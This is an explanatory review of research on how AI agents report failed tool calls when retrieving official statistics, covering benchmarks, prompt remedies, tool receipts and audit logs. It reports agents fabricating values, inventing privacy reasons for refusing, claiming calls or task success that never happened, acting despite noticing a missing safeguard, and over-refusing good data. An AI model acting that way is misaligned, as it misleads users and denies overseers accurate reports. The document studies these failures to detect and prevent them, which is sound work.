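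This approach had a serious side effect in Llama models. When access was denied and retrying was pointless, Llama 3.3 70B normally stopped in 95% of cases. With the failed call removed, it stopped in only 2%, despite the note that retrying would not help. Keeping the failed call and adding the note as a new user message raised the stopping rate to 100%.

Woo and colleagues then built this last version into the software that runs the model and tested it on ToolMaze. Success after error messages rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. But the software inferred the type of error from the message's wording, and it gave the right advice for only 29.8% of the errors. Supplying the exact type of fault raised success by another 17 to 19 points. This suggests that an agency that writes its own MCP server could help agents by stating in each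 error message whether trying again is likely to work. The tests used open models with at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest models may need less help.

### What this means for government APIs

None of these experiments was designed to test live government services, and none produced results on rate limits, expired keys or partial pages from such a service. Only one question, in the GSA pilot, involved a government endpoint that was down, and its outcome is unclear.

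The experiments don't represent rate limits well. ToolMaze includes "too many requests" among its temporary errors but gives no separate result for it, and RetryRealistic doesn't include it. In RetryRealistic, a temporary fault is as likely to have cleared after one second as after one hour. A real rate limit normally lifts after a set time, so an agent that immediately retries five times may fail five times. A limit that outlasts the conversation is in effect a permanent fault.

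An expired key most resembles RetryRealistic's authentication fault. After that fault, a third of answers were correct and about half were honest failures. The agent can't renew a key that belongs to the MCP server's operator. Woo and colleagues also ran a small test in which a coding agent had to fetch data from a service that refused access. Without their software, the agent wrote a results file with made-up content in two of six runs with Qwen3-8B and three of six with Qwen3-32B. With it, the agent reported the problem in all twelve runs.

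When an endpoint is down for a long time, an agent may look for the figure elsewhere. RetryRealistic rewards this because its alternative routes lead to the same answer. But alternative sources for official statistics often measure something slightly different, as Feeding America's food insecurity rate does. RetryRealistic's recovery rates therefore probably overstate how often an agent would find the right official figure by another route.

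After returning a partial page, a real API will usually supply the next page on request, but the agent first has to notice that there is one. RetryRealistic, by contrast, returns damaged data again if the agent repeats the call.

Incomplete and oversized replies also occur outside the laboratory. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) classified 407 reported problems with MCP servers. Seven concerned replies that were too large or badly divided, which can exceed the amount of text a model can read. Of the practitioners surveyed, 66.7% had encountered faults in the handling of tool replies, a higher share than for any other type of fault. The study covers the software and not how agents react to it, so it does not measure how often such faults lead to wrong figures.

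An agency could use Mazumder and Lia's method to test this without disrupting its service. It would record its API's real replies to a set of questions, remove the later rows from some of the replies, and count how often the agent detects the missing rows.

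## Does an agent say so when its tool returned nothing usable?

The agents in RetryRealistic could often still reach the right answer by retrying or taking another route. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tests agents when neither option works. The tool never returns the answer, so a good agent can only tell the user that it could not get the figure.

The test has 1,024 questions about 16 invented in-house systems for things such as bank accounts, staff records and flights. One question asks for the balance of account ACCT-88213-K. All the names and values are fictional, so the model can't know them from its training data. The model has one tool for each system and must call it on the first turn. It may call the tool again on the next two turns, but every call returns the same unusable payload.

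The main results cover 688 of the questions. In the other 336, the user asks for something the tool was never meant to provide, so an agent that refused for that reason would be telling the truth.

### Four kinds of reply

A larger model, which the team checked against a human annotator on only 30 replies, compared each reply with the payload and the tool's description. It then assigned one of four labels. In these examples, the tool has returned "#Zx!!" instead of a balance:

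| Label | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Honest report | Withholds the value and blames the failed retrieval | "The account service returned an unreadable value, so I cannot give you the balance." |
| Unfaithful refusal | Withholds the value and gives a false reason | "I am not able to access account balances." |
| Hedged answer | Gives a value with a warning | "The balance appears to be #Zx!!, though this may be corrupted." |
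| Fabrication | Gives a value without a warning | "The current balance is $4,182.30." |

The unfaithful refusal is false because the tool exists to look up account balances. Sethi and colleagues count it as dishonest, along with fabrication:

```
dishonest rate = (fabrications + unfaithful refusals) / all trials with a failed tool
```

Hedged answers don't count as dishonest, but only one of 5,111 replies was hedged, so this hardly affects the results. Fabrication includes invented values, replies that repeat the unusable content ("The current balance is #Zx!!"), and replies that treat missing data as zero.

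### The effect of an error signal

The team mainly tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the GSA team had also used in July 2025. One prompt, similar to those companies use in deployed assistants, told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. With this prompt, 14.10% of replies (97 of 688) were dishonest, and all but one of those were fabrications. With a neutral prompt that left out the instruction, the rate was 10.17%.

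The type of failure mattered far more than the prompt. Each row of this table covers 86 questions:

| Failure | What the tool returned | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted | "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | Unreadable characters | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Stale | Outdated or unavailable value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Wrong structure | No field for the value | 11.6% | 14.0% |
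| Empty | No data | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Truncated | Reply cut off before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error | Error status | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | Error status | 1.2% | 0.0% |

Server errors and timeouts are signalled failures, while the other six fault types return a success status. With the deployment prompt, the model was honest about all 172 signalled failures and dishonest about 18.8% of the unsignalled ones. The overall rate of 14.10% therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of faults, a quarter of which were signalled, and would be higher for a service that rarely reports its errors.

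The 45.3% for redacted values is probably less alarming than it looks. A model that replies "The balance is [REDACTED]" has taken the instruction to use the returned value too literally, but the user can see that the figure is missing. The results don't separate such replies from invented balances. For official statistics, the 18.6% for stale data may be more worrying, because an old unemployment rate looks just like a current one.

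Truncated replies caused very little dishonesty in Sethi and colleagues' tests, although partial data caused the most fabrication in RetryRealistic. Sethi and colleagues cut the reply off before the requested value, so there was nothing to report, while RetryRealistic's agents received part of a table, which they could still add up. An agent that received only the first 1,000 rows from an agency's API could do the same.

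The zero for signalled failures also needs caution, because 14.7% of runs with a timeout in RetryRealistic ended in fabrication. Those tasks were longer and any wrong calculation counted as fabrication, whereas here the agent only had to look up one value. An error message strongly protects against inventing a value in a single lookup, but an agent that keeps working after the error can still end up with a wrong figure.

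### Framework prompts and other models

Many developers build agents with ready-made frameworks that come with their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none told the model what to do when a tool fails. They then tested three:

| Framework prompt | Dishonest rate |
|---|---|
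| CrewAI | 24.67% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% |
| smolagents | 12.06% |

CrewAI's prompt has the firmest instruction to give a final answer, which may explain its high rate. But the team tested CrewAI and LlamaIndex by replaying a single turn instead of letting the agent call the tool in a live loop. Only the smolagents rate is directly comparable with the 14.10%, and it is slightly lower.

The team also ran three other models with the neutral and deployment prompts. Adding the instruction to rely on the tool's value raised fabrication by 17.49 percentage points in Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 15.33 in gpt-oss-20b and 6.24 in gpt-oss-120b. Fabrication therefore rose in all four models. However, a stricter version of the instruction did not make Gemini 2.5 Flash worse, and 12.06% of its replies were dishonest. All four models are small or from 2025, and the breakdown by type of failure covers only Gemini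 2.5 Flash.

### Requiring a status line

The team's remedy is an addition to the prompt that requires the model to write one line before its answer, stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED". If the query for Wayne County returned no row for 2022, a reply might read (an illustration):

```
retrieval_status: FAILED
CDC PLACES returned no 2022 row for Wayne County, so I can't give the rate.
```

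With this addition, the dishonest rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, or from 97 replies to 6. The team compared it with two instructions that told the model to check the payload but gave it no set way to report a failure:

| Prompt | Dishonest rate | Questions improved | Questions made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment prompt | 14.10% | – | – |
| Check added to the prompt | 6.54% | 67 | 15 |
| Check replaces the instruction to rely on the tool's value | 4.51% | 73 | 7 |
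| Status line added to the prompt | 0.87% | 92 | 1 |

Sethi and colleagues conclude that the status line works because it gives the model an alternative to answering. This is plausible, but the added text also lists what counts as a failure, including error messages, missing or redacted values, and garbled or wrongly structured replies. That list covers most of the faults in the test, so the model may have improved partly because the prompt described them in advance. A fairer comparison would add the same list to the other two instructions.

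The team held back half of the 16 systems until it had chosen the status line as the remedy, which guards against choosing one that happened to suit particular systems. But every system had the same eight types of failure, so this doesn't show that the status line would work on a new type.

The addition also helped with the frameworks' own prompts, though less. It cut the dishonest rate from 28.29% to 6.09% with CrewAI's prompt (on the held-back systems only), from 13.41% to 3.56% with LlamaIndex's, and from 12.06% to 5.81% with smolagents'. A developer could add the text without changing anything else, but the rate would probably stay above 1%.

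Software can read the status line and warn the user or stop the answer. When the model wrote "FAILED", the judge labelled 99.69% to 99.89% of replies honest reports, depending on the set of results. When the model left the line out, 45.8% to 49.1% of replies were fabrications, so a missing line is also a useful warning.

Even with the status line, in some replies the model correctly wrote "FAILED" but gave a false reason for withholding the value. The test also doesn't show whether "OK" is reliable, because no payload contained the requested value. An agent that received data for only the first thirteen Michigan counties could write "OK" and report the highest value among them as the highest in the state. This would be another case of silent ingestion, and the status line would wrongly suggest that the answer had been checked.

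### Does permission to decline make agents refuse good data?

Every payload was unusable, so an agent that always wrote "FAILED" would have scored a perfect 0%. The test therefore can't show whether the status line makes agents withhold good figures, and Sethi and colleagues did not measure this separately.

Even a small increase in such refusals would matter, because most calls succeed. Suppose 50 of an assistant's 1,000 calls return unusable data, with the same mix of faults as in the test. With the deployment prompt, the assistant would give about seven dishonest replies, and the status line would cut this to fewer than one. But if the line also made the assistant withhold 1% of the 950 good figures, users would lose nine or ten correct answers. A developer would need both numbers to decide whether the status line is worthwhile.

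*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) comes closest to measuring whether agents say so when a tool returns nothing usable. In its tests, agents counted how many of 400 catalogue records met two or three conditions. A faulty service might ignore one condition but still return a success status and a plausible number. The team ran the same tasks with and without faults so it could measure both wrong answers and unnecessary refusals.

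Some agents received a warning when a count failed an automatic check. The software that runs the agent sent extra queries to test whether the counts were consistent:

```
matches with a condition + matches without it = matches when the condition is dropped
```

For example, the number of federal awards to non-profits in Texas plus the number to all other recipients there should equal the total number of awards in the state. If the API ignores the recipient filter, it returns the total both times, and the sum is twice the total.

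The table gives averages for seven open models and for three newer OpenAI models (GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna). "Permission" means telling the model it may answer that the count cannot be determined.

| Condition | Open models: wrong with a fault | Open models: correct without a fault | GPT-5.6: wrong with a fault | GPT-5.6: correct without a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 74.0% | 84.9% | 70.2% | 92.1% |
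| Permission only | 73.3% | 86.1% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Warning only | 70.1% | 86.3% | 42.8% | 71.8% |
| Warning and permission | 18.2% | 83.5% | 27.8% | 78.7% |
| Software withholds the count | 1.7% | 84.9% | 0.5% | 98.1% |

Permission alone did not make the open models refuse good data, but it hardly reduced wrong answers, because the false counts looked normal. It helped only when the model also had evidence of a fault, which is a good reason to doubt that a status line would catch a plausible but wrong official figure.

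The GPT-5.6 models' accuracy on fault-free tasks was 13 percentage points lower with a warning and permission than with no protection. Permission does not seem to be the cause, since accuracy fell by 20 points with the warning alone. When the models had to run the consistency check themselves, they gave wrong answers in only 4.5% of faulty runs, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell to 20.4%. Dip and colleagues take this to mean that the models mostly refused.

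These results suggest that permission to decline does little harm, while asking a model to verify its data can make it far too cautious. The status line does both, so it may or may not make the model too cautious when the data is good. Repeating the original test with usable payloads mixed in would show whether it does.

The method in the bottom row of the table does not rely on the model's judgement. The software withholds any count that fails the check, so the agent can report only counts that pass. This nearly eliminated wrong answers without reducing accuracy on fault-free tasks, but it seldom recovered the right count after a fault. It also works only for faults that the check can detect. On six new fault types, 24.5% of answers were still wrong.

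Such faults also occur in real services. Dip and colleagues found that 11 of 15 public research APIs failed silently in some way, such as ignoring a misspelled filter, and one count was 691 times too large. They also gave the open models slightly wrong documentation for nine real APIs, including one from the US National Center for Biotechnology Information. The agents reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. When software rejected any parameter missing from the API's published list, that rate fell to 21.0% and most answers were correct. An agency could add this check to its own MCP server.

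### Invented reasons for refusing

Unfaithful refusals were rare in tests by Sethi and colleagues, making up at most 1.74% of replies in any condition. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) tested whether ordinary safety instructions make such refusals more common. Singh ran GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B as agents with 12 simulated business tools, which returned a success status with empty, null, malformed or truncated data.

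With a neutral prompt, one of 396 valid replies (0.25%) was an unfaithful refusal. Singh then added an instruction to prioritise privacy and data security and not to share restricted information, and the rate rose to 15 of 380 (3.95%). In one case, a user asked for a patient's allergy history and the agent blamed "privacy and security protocols", although no rule prohibited the lookup and the tool had returned no usable data.

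The increase is very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain because only one reply in the neutral condition was an unfaithful refusal. Nine of the 15 cases involved the medical records tool, and none involved financial or inventory tools, so the problem may be rare for ordinary economic statistics. It could be more common for data on health or small areas. A false privacy explanation would be believable there because statistical agencies do suppress some figures to protect people's identities.

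An invented reason also hides the fault from the operator, who may mistake a broken service for a proper refusal. Singh proposes flagging replies that contain words such as "privacy" or "restricted" when the payload is empty or malformed. In the neutral runs, this rule raised no false alarms, but it missed the only unfaithful refusal, which gave the limits of the model's functions as the reason. The status line would be a better signal in such cases because it doesn't depend on how the reply is worded.

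Singh also reports that 56.6% of replies with the neutral prompt were fabrications, but this rate is not comparable with the 14.10%. Telling a user that there was "no profile data available" counted as fabrication, while "unable to retrieve the profile" counted as honest. An empty result may mean either that no record exists or that the lookup failed, so the two replies do differ. But many APIs return an empty list because nothing matched, so "no profile data available" is often a fair reading of the data. For an agent querying USAspending, the safest wording would be that the search returned no awards, without claiming that there were none.

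### When the tool contradicts the model's memory

An agent can also mislead the user when its tool works, by replacing the returned figure with one it remembers. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested this with 750 questions in finance, medicine, law, cybersecurity and real estate. For each question, the simulated tool returned a value different from the one a model had likely memorised. For example, if a model remembered Wayne County's food insecurity rate as 19.4%, the tool in such a test might return 22.6%, and the model would have to report 22.6% to pass.

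The best of 19 models, Grok 4.3, called the tool and used its result properly in 86.33% of cases. Most of its failures came from not calling the tool at all:

| Model | Used the result properly | Did not call the tool | Ignored the result | Added invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 86.33% | 11.80% | 1.74% | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.28% | 15.64% | 4.41% | 0.67% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 79.14% | 14.17% | 5.48% | 1.20% |
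| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.58% | 24.23% | 11.17% | 2.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.32% | 20.64% | 30.43% | 1.61% |

Apart from the two Llama models, no model ignored the result in more than 5.48% of tasks. Invented details, such as dates and status fields that the tool did not return, were rarer still. They could be serious in official statistics, where an agent might give a correct figure with a made-up "as of" date.

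Models ignored tool results most often in finance, with a median rate of 12.24% across the 17 models other than Llama, compared with 0.68% in cybersecurity. Soni suggests that the stock prices and similar figures a tool returns compete with values the model remembers. Well-known economic statistics could have the same problem. But both rates come from a simple rule that checks whether the expected value appears in the answer, which can miss a correct paraphrase. Finance was also the domain where the rule and the two language models grading the answers agreed least, so the true rate there is probably lower.

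ToolFailBench rewards a model for trusting a surprising result, while ToolMaze rewards it for rejecting a bad one. An agent that queries government data needs to do both. A revised GDP figure may be right even though it contradicts the model's memory, and a figure that matches its memory may be out of date. A model can't reliably distinguish these cases using only the number, which is another reason for a service to return the date and edition of each figure.

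The benchmark also has 250 questions that need no tool. Most models answered these directly, but Llama 3.1 70B called a tool for 77.73% of them and Llama 3.1 8B for 98.39%. Qwen2.5 72B, about the same size as the larger Llama model, never called one. Training therefore seems to matter more than size in whether a model calls tools it doesn't need.

### When no available tool can answer the question

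In the GSA pilot, Claude sometimes used an unsuitable tool when the server did not cover a question. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests how models respond in similar situations. In one example, the user asks for a student's grades, but the only available tool looks up student records.

Unlike BFCL, When2Call records what a model does when it doesn't call a tool. The model can call a tool, ask for missing information, say that it can't answer, or answer directly. A direct answer is always wrong, because every question needs live data, a database or a specialised tool.

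Some questions came with no tools, yet models often tried to call one. GPT-4o did so in 26% of these cases, GPT-4o mini in 41% and Llama 3.1 8B in 67%. The GPT rates are imprecise because those models were tested on a smaller question set, which included only 18 questions without tools. Qwen and xLAM models made fewer such calls but rarely reported that they couldn't answer. They often gave a direct answer or asked for more information. All of these models date from 2024 or earlier.

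Ross and colleagues also measured how training models to decline affects their accuracy. Adding When2Call examples to the training of a model with 4 billion parameters reduced its rate of invented tool calls from 16% to 4.3%. But its accuracy on ordinary BFCL calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%, because it had become too cautious. A different method, which showed the model a good and a bad response to each question, reduced invented calls to 1.9% with a smaller loss of accuracy (to 54.0%). For a model twice the size, the same method reduced invented calls from 19% to 1.2% without reducing accuracy.

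*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ by one small change to the request, the data or the tools, so that the agent should complete one and decline the other. An agent must get both right to score, so one that always acts or always declines gets zero. This design would also suit a test of the status line.

Two of the eight categories cover missing tools and tools that fail. The table gives the share of pairs that each model got completely right. The figures in brackets show how often the model correctly declined when it had completed the other task in the pair.

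| Model | Missing tool | Failed tool |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.7% (100%) | 49.2% (60.3%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.1% (100%) | 63.7% (87.1%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.0% (100%) | 66.3% (96.2%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.4% (77.8%) | 76.1% (92.9%) |
| GPT-4o | 38.0% (47.5%) | 62.3% (81.0%) |

The strongest 2026 models are much better than GPT-4o at recognising that a tool is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was nearly perfect at this but often carried on after a tool had failed. Opus 4.7 nearly always declined correctly after a failure, and its lower overall score on tool failures came mostly from not completing tasks it should have. With only 30 to 39 pairs in each category, small differences between models mean little. About half of all pairs ask the agent to change something, such as by making a bank transfer, rather than report information.

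Agents sometimes recognised a problem and continued anyway. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 noted that a verification tool was missing, then made a $500 transfer. In three categories, the problem appears only during the task. In 74% of the cases in these categories where the agent failed to decline, it had already seen the problem in a tool's reply.

Agents correctly refused or asked for clarification in 59.9% of runs across all the tasks they should have declined. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never told the user that anything was wrong. Liu and colleagues count this as a failure, because a user who gets no explanation can't tell whether the figure doesn't exist, the service is down or the agent stopped.

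## How can an evaluator tell whether the agent made the call it describes?

When an agent writes that it looked up a figure in CDC PLACES, it is making a claim about its own actions. To check that claim, an evaluator needs a record that the model did not write.

### Three records of the same lookup

A lookup can leave three records: the agent's answer, the log of the runtime (the software that executes the model's tool calls), and the data service's log of incoming requests.

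Suppose a user asks for the 2022 food insecurity rates in Wayne and Oakland counties. In this invented example, the agent replies, "CDC PLACES gives 19.4% for Wayne County and 11.8% for Oakland County. I checked both against Census Bureau data." The runtime log reads:

```
10:02:11  get_cdc_places_data  county=Wayne    isError=false  2 rows
10:02:13  get_cdc_places_data  county=Oakland  isError=true   rate limit exceeded
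10:02:16  final answer sent
```

The log supports only the claim about Wayne County. The call for Oakland County failed, but the agent gave a figure as if the call had succeeded. The agent also cited the Census Bureau without querying it. CDC's log would show one successful request and one refused request, and the Census Bureau's would show no requests from the agent.

The runtime log and the service's log can also differ. If an MCP server answers from a stored copy of the data, the runtime logs a successful call but CDC receives no request. Software can also change a call on its way from the model to the program that runs it. In *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 47,828 commands from real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code's command tool changed 12.0% of commands that contained code, escape sequences or long text. When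 it changed backslashes, the wrong action ran without an error message in 80.7% of cases. Judgments based on the trace attributed 95.1% of failures to the model, although more than half arose on the path between the model and the program.

A simple API query contains little of the text that caused these changes, so the rate is probably much lower for government data. Even so, an evaluator should record each call both as the model wrote it and as the server sent it. Evaluators outside an agency can rarely see the agency's log, but they can run the MCP server themselves and record the queries it sends.

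*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, distinguishes records by their origin. The agent reports "declared" records about itself, the runtime produces "instrumented" ones, and a person or model works out "inferred" ones afterwards. The model's written reasoning is also declared, so "I have now checked PLACES" is no better evidence of a call in the reasoning than in the answer.

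### Validating the calls that ran

In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, Gurram (2026) checks agents' traces with a program instead of a language model. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Most of these always return the same result for the same parameters, so the program can recompute what a correct call would have returned. A run must pass every check that applies to it:

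| Check | What the run must show |
|---|---|
| Tools | The agent ran every call that the request needs |
| Parameters | The executed values match the request |
| State | Any changes, such as a booking, are the ones the user asked for |
| Answer | The required values are present and match the correct tool output |

An agent that gave 19.4% for Wayne County from memory would fail the first check, despite having the right figure.

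Ordinary scoring can fail to detect that an agent never made a call. On the same 306 traces, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% under a simple text-matching rule and 5.6% under the validator. It had executed no tool in 94% of the traces, but its answers often mentioned the right city or event, which was enough to satisfy the text-matching rule.

Human annotators also missed such cases. Three of them labelled a sample of traces, and the validator's result differed from their majority label on 18 of the 85 traces it could check. In eight of these, the agent had described a plausible result without executing any tool. The annotators compared answers with task descriptions, which didn't contain the correct values. When Gurram compared all 18 cases with the correct tool outputs, the outputs supported the validator in 16 and the annotators in none.

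The validator's accuracy depends on its list of required calls. The benchmark's stored list contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks (38%), so Gurram derived the required calls from the requests instead.

Gurram also measured how far one error spreads. After the model wrote its first call, the software replaced one value in it with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London. The agent received the data for Manchester and continued. Gurram compared each altered run with an unaltered run of the same model on the same task.

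| Runs compared | Pairs | Wrong without the change | Wrong with the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,085 | 52.4% | 74.5% |
| Those where the changed run made calls and none was rejected as invalid | 376 | 26.3% | 71.0% |

Across all pairs, 286 went from right to wrong and 47 went from wrong to right, so the share that were wrong rose by 22.0 percentage points. In the second row it rose by 44.7 points, but that figure is a less reliable estimate of the change's effect because Gurram selected those pairs by what happened after the change.

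In 157 of the 286 pairs that turned wrong, the agent never repeated the call with the right value. In 152 of those, the model had originally written the correct value, so an evaluator who read only the model's output would have found nothing wrong with the call. Another 39 pairs ended in a refusal, which also counts as wrong here.

Earlier versions of the paper also estimated how often an error passed from one stage of a run to the next. Gurram withdrew those figures after finding that the way the stages were defined partly determined the result. The current experiment measures only how changing the first call affects the final outcome.

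The error rates without any change were high partly because the test software's prompt did not list the tools' parameters. When Gurram added them, GPT-4o mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

### Claiming a result without a call

Gurram counted a run as invented tool use if the agent obtained no tool output but claimed an action or result that depended on one. The rates come from the runs with the changed first call, though a run without a call had nothing to change. This table shows eight of the 13 models, all released by mid-2025:

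| Model | Runs | No tool call | Invented tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 200 | 63.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 200 | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 200 | 40.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 200 | 60.0% | 14.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 200 | 15.0% | 11.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 14.0% | 10.5% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 200 | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

These are lower bounds, because the rule that detects such claims missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged. GPT-4.1 mini rarely skipped the tool, but when it did, it invented a result in 28 of 30 runs by the language model's count, compared with 29 of 120 for GPT-4o mini.

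The test software caused much of the problem. In 462 of the 469 runs where a commercial model made no call, the model had written both a call and a final answer in one output. The software accepted the answer and ended the run without executing the call. The model had tried to use the tool but wrote a result before receiving one. Qwen2.5 14B made calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. A developer could prevent many of these cases by making the model stop after it writes a call, or by rejecting any answer that follows an unexecuted call.

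The behaviour also occurred with real tools. Four OpenAI models each attempted 80 other tasks with simulated and real tools. They gave confident answers without a successful call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones.

### Tool receipts

A tool receipt is a signed record that the runtime creates for each call. Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that compares an agent's claims with these receipts before the user sees the answer. For the Wayne County question, it would work like this:

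1. The model requests the data and the runtime executes the call.
2. The runtime records the tool's name, the time, the number of results and key facts from the reply. It also records a hash of the parameters and one of the reply. A hash is a short code computed from data, and any change to the data produces a different code.
3. The runtime signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives, so the model can't forge one.
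4. The model receives the data and the receipt's ID. It writes an answer and labels each claim as, for example, a direct result, an inference or a statement that nothing was found.
5. A checker looks up the receipt in the ledger, verifies the signature and compares the claims with the recorded count and facts.
6. The user receives the answer with labels showing how well the receipts support it.

The receipt might look like this (an illustration with Basu's fields, leaving out the call's duration):

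```
id:            r-0412
tool_name:     get_cdc_places_data
input_hash:    hash of the parameters
output_hash:   hash of the reply
result_count:  2
facts:         county=Wayne, crude=19.4, age_adjusted=20.3
timestamp_ms:  1753700000000
signature:     HMAC(id | tool_name | input_hash | output_hash | timestamp_ms, key)
```

Basu tested the system on 1,800 synthetic responses in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third were correct, and the rest each contained one of six types of inserted error, with 200 examples of each type.

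| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Reference to a call that never ran | 94.2% |
| Claim that nothing was found when the tool returned results | 91.3% |
| Changed fact | 89.1% |
| Changed number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never opened | 78.4% |

Basu reports that the system detected 91% of errors overall and wrongly flagged 4% of correct responses. The 91% matches the average across the four languages, but the average across the six error types is only 87%. The two averages should be the same, because both breakdowns divide the same responses into equal-sized groups.

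The test probably makes invented calls look easier to detect than they are. Basu inserted a receipt ID that didn't exist, which a checker can look up. A real agent might write "according to CDC PLACES" without any ID, and the checker would first have to recognise this as a claim about a call. The labels in step 4 help, but the share of responses that included them ranged from about 85% for open models to 92% for Claude.

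According to Basu, an evaluator can also use the ledger to find omitted calls, because it would contain a receipt that the answer never mentions. None of the six inserted errors tests this. Leaving out a result is not always a mistake, since an agent may make an exploratory query that the user doesn't need to hear about.

Basu states that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula doesn't include the count or the extracted facts. Someone with access to the ledger could therefore change either without invalidating the signature. An evaluator who has kept the original reply could still check it against the signed hash and recount the results.

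A receipt cannot show that the agent made the right query. If a user asks about West Lafayette, Indiana, and the agent queries West Lafayette, Ohio, the receipt is genuine and the reported figure matches it. The receipt stores the parameters only as a hash, so an evaluator can test whether they equal an expected set but can't read which town the agent chose. The parameter check in Gurram's validator can catch this error if the runtime also keeps the parameters themselves. A receipt also doesn't reveal faulty data from the service. Basu found that 98.7% of claims with the highest trust label were correct, and most of the incorrect ones repeated an error in the tool's output.

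### False claims of success

Agents also claim to have completed tasks that failed. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success". In one example, an airline agent tells a customer that it has updated a booking and refunded $686, but the database contains no such change.

Advani analysed 9,876 customer-service runs by eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Agents failed in 1,730 runs and falsely claimed success in 616 of those, or 36% of failures and about 6% of all runs. The share of failures falsely claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen's written reasoning tended to explain why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

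False success made up almost half of the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. This suggests that agents make fewer false claims when someone else can verify them, but Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the telecom tasks differ in other ways and include only 15 cases.

A second benchmark, AppWorld, covers personal apps. When agents failed a task and reported a status, they reported success 75.8% of the time. Advani included only two agent designs, because the others always reported success, and used older models such as GPT-4o. The rate of false success reports was 94.5% for Spotify tasks, which mostly involve reading data, and 65.2% for Amazon tasks, which require actions such as placing an order. Looking up a statistic is closer to the Spotify tasks, because it doesn't change a database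 that an evaluator could inspect.

Language models were poor at detecting false success. Advani asked five of them whether agents had completed the customer-service tasks, and used AUROC to measure how well their answers separated false successes from real ones. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and giving it the full task specification did not help. The models tended to treat confident language as evidence of success.

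Advani also reports a best score of 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence against the judges because the test compared false successes with failures that the agents had reported. A judge that correctly marked all of these tasks as incomplete could still score near 0.5.

A simple classifier based on word frequencies did better than the judges on the customer-service runs. When each method flagged the most suspicious 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. But half of the runs the classifier flagged were genuine successes, so Advani recommends it only for choosing which runs a person should review. It also performed much worse when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail tasks, or the reverse.

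An evaluator can check an agent's claim about an action more directly by looking for the matching call than by judging the wording. *Epistemic Guard* (2026) proposes software that compares such claims with signed receipts before the reply reaches the user. It checks claims about changes, such as a refund, so it would not cover an agent's claim to have retrieved a statistic.

### What a complete record contains

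Wang and colleagues say a record of a tool call needs five things: the tool, its schema (the formal description of its parameters), the argument values, the result, and where the agent used it. The table applies this list to government data and adds details from the other studies.

| Part of the record | Why an evaluator needs it |
|---|---|
| Tool and schema | To check whether the tool existed and which values it accepted |
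| Parameters, as written and as executed | To find a wrong year or place, or a change on the way |
| Execution status | To tell a call that never ran from one that ran and failed |
| Full reply, with its hash | To check what the agent received |
| Time and edition of the data | To avoid comparing the answer with a later revision |
| Claims that used the reply | To connect the call to the answer |

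The last two rows matter because genuine records can be wrongly combined. *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a valid citation and a valid trace may belong to different claims, runs or versions of a source. For example, a developer could attach a receipt from summer 2025 to an answer an agent gave after CDC replaced the data at the same address. The paper proposes a receipt that binds the exact claim to the passage that supports it, the steps that led to it and the version of the source.

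The record also needs protection against later changes. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of such protection in the descriptions of the systems they reviewed, so whoever runs the agent could edit or shorten the log. That matters little to a developer looking for a bug, but an agency auditing a company's assistant would be relying on the company's own log. Basu's signatures only partly solve this, because the key that verifies them can also create new ones. *Epistemic Guard* uses public-key signatures, which an auditor can verify but not forge. The company could still sign a false record if it controlled the signing software.

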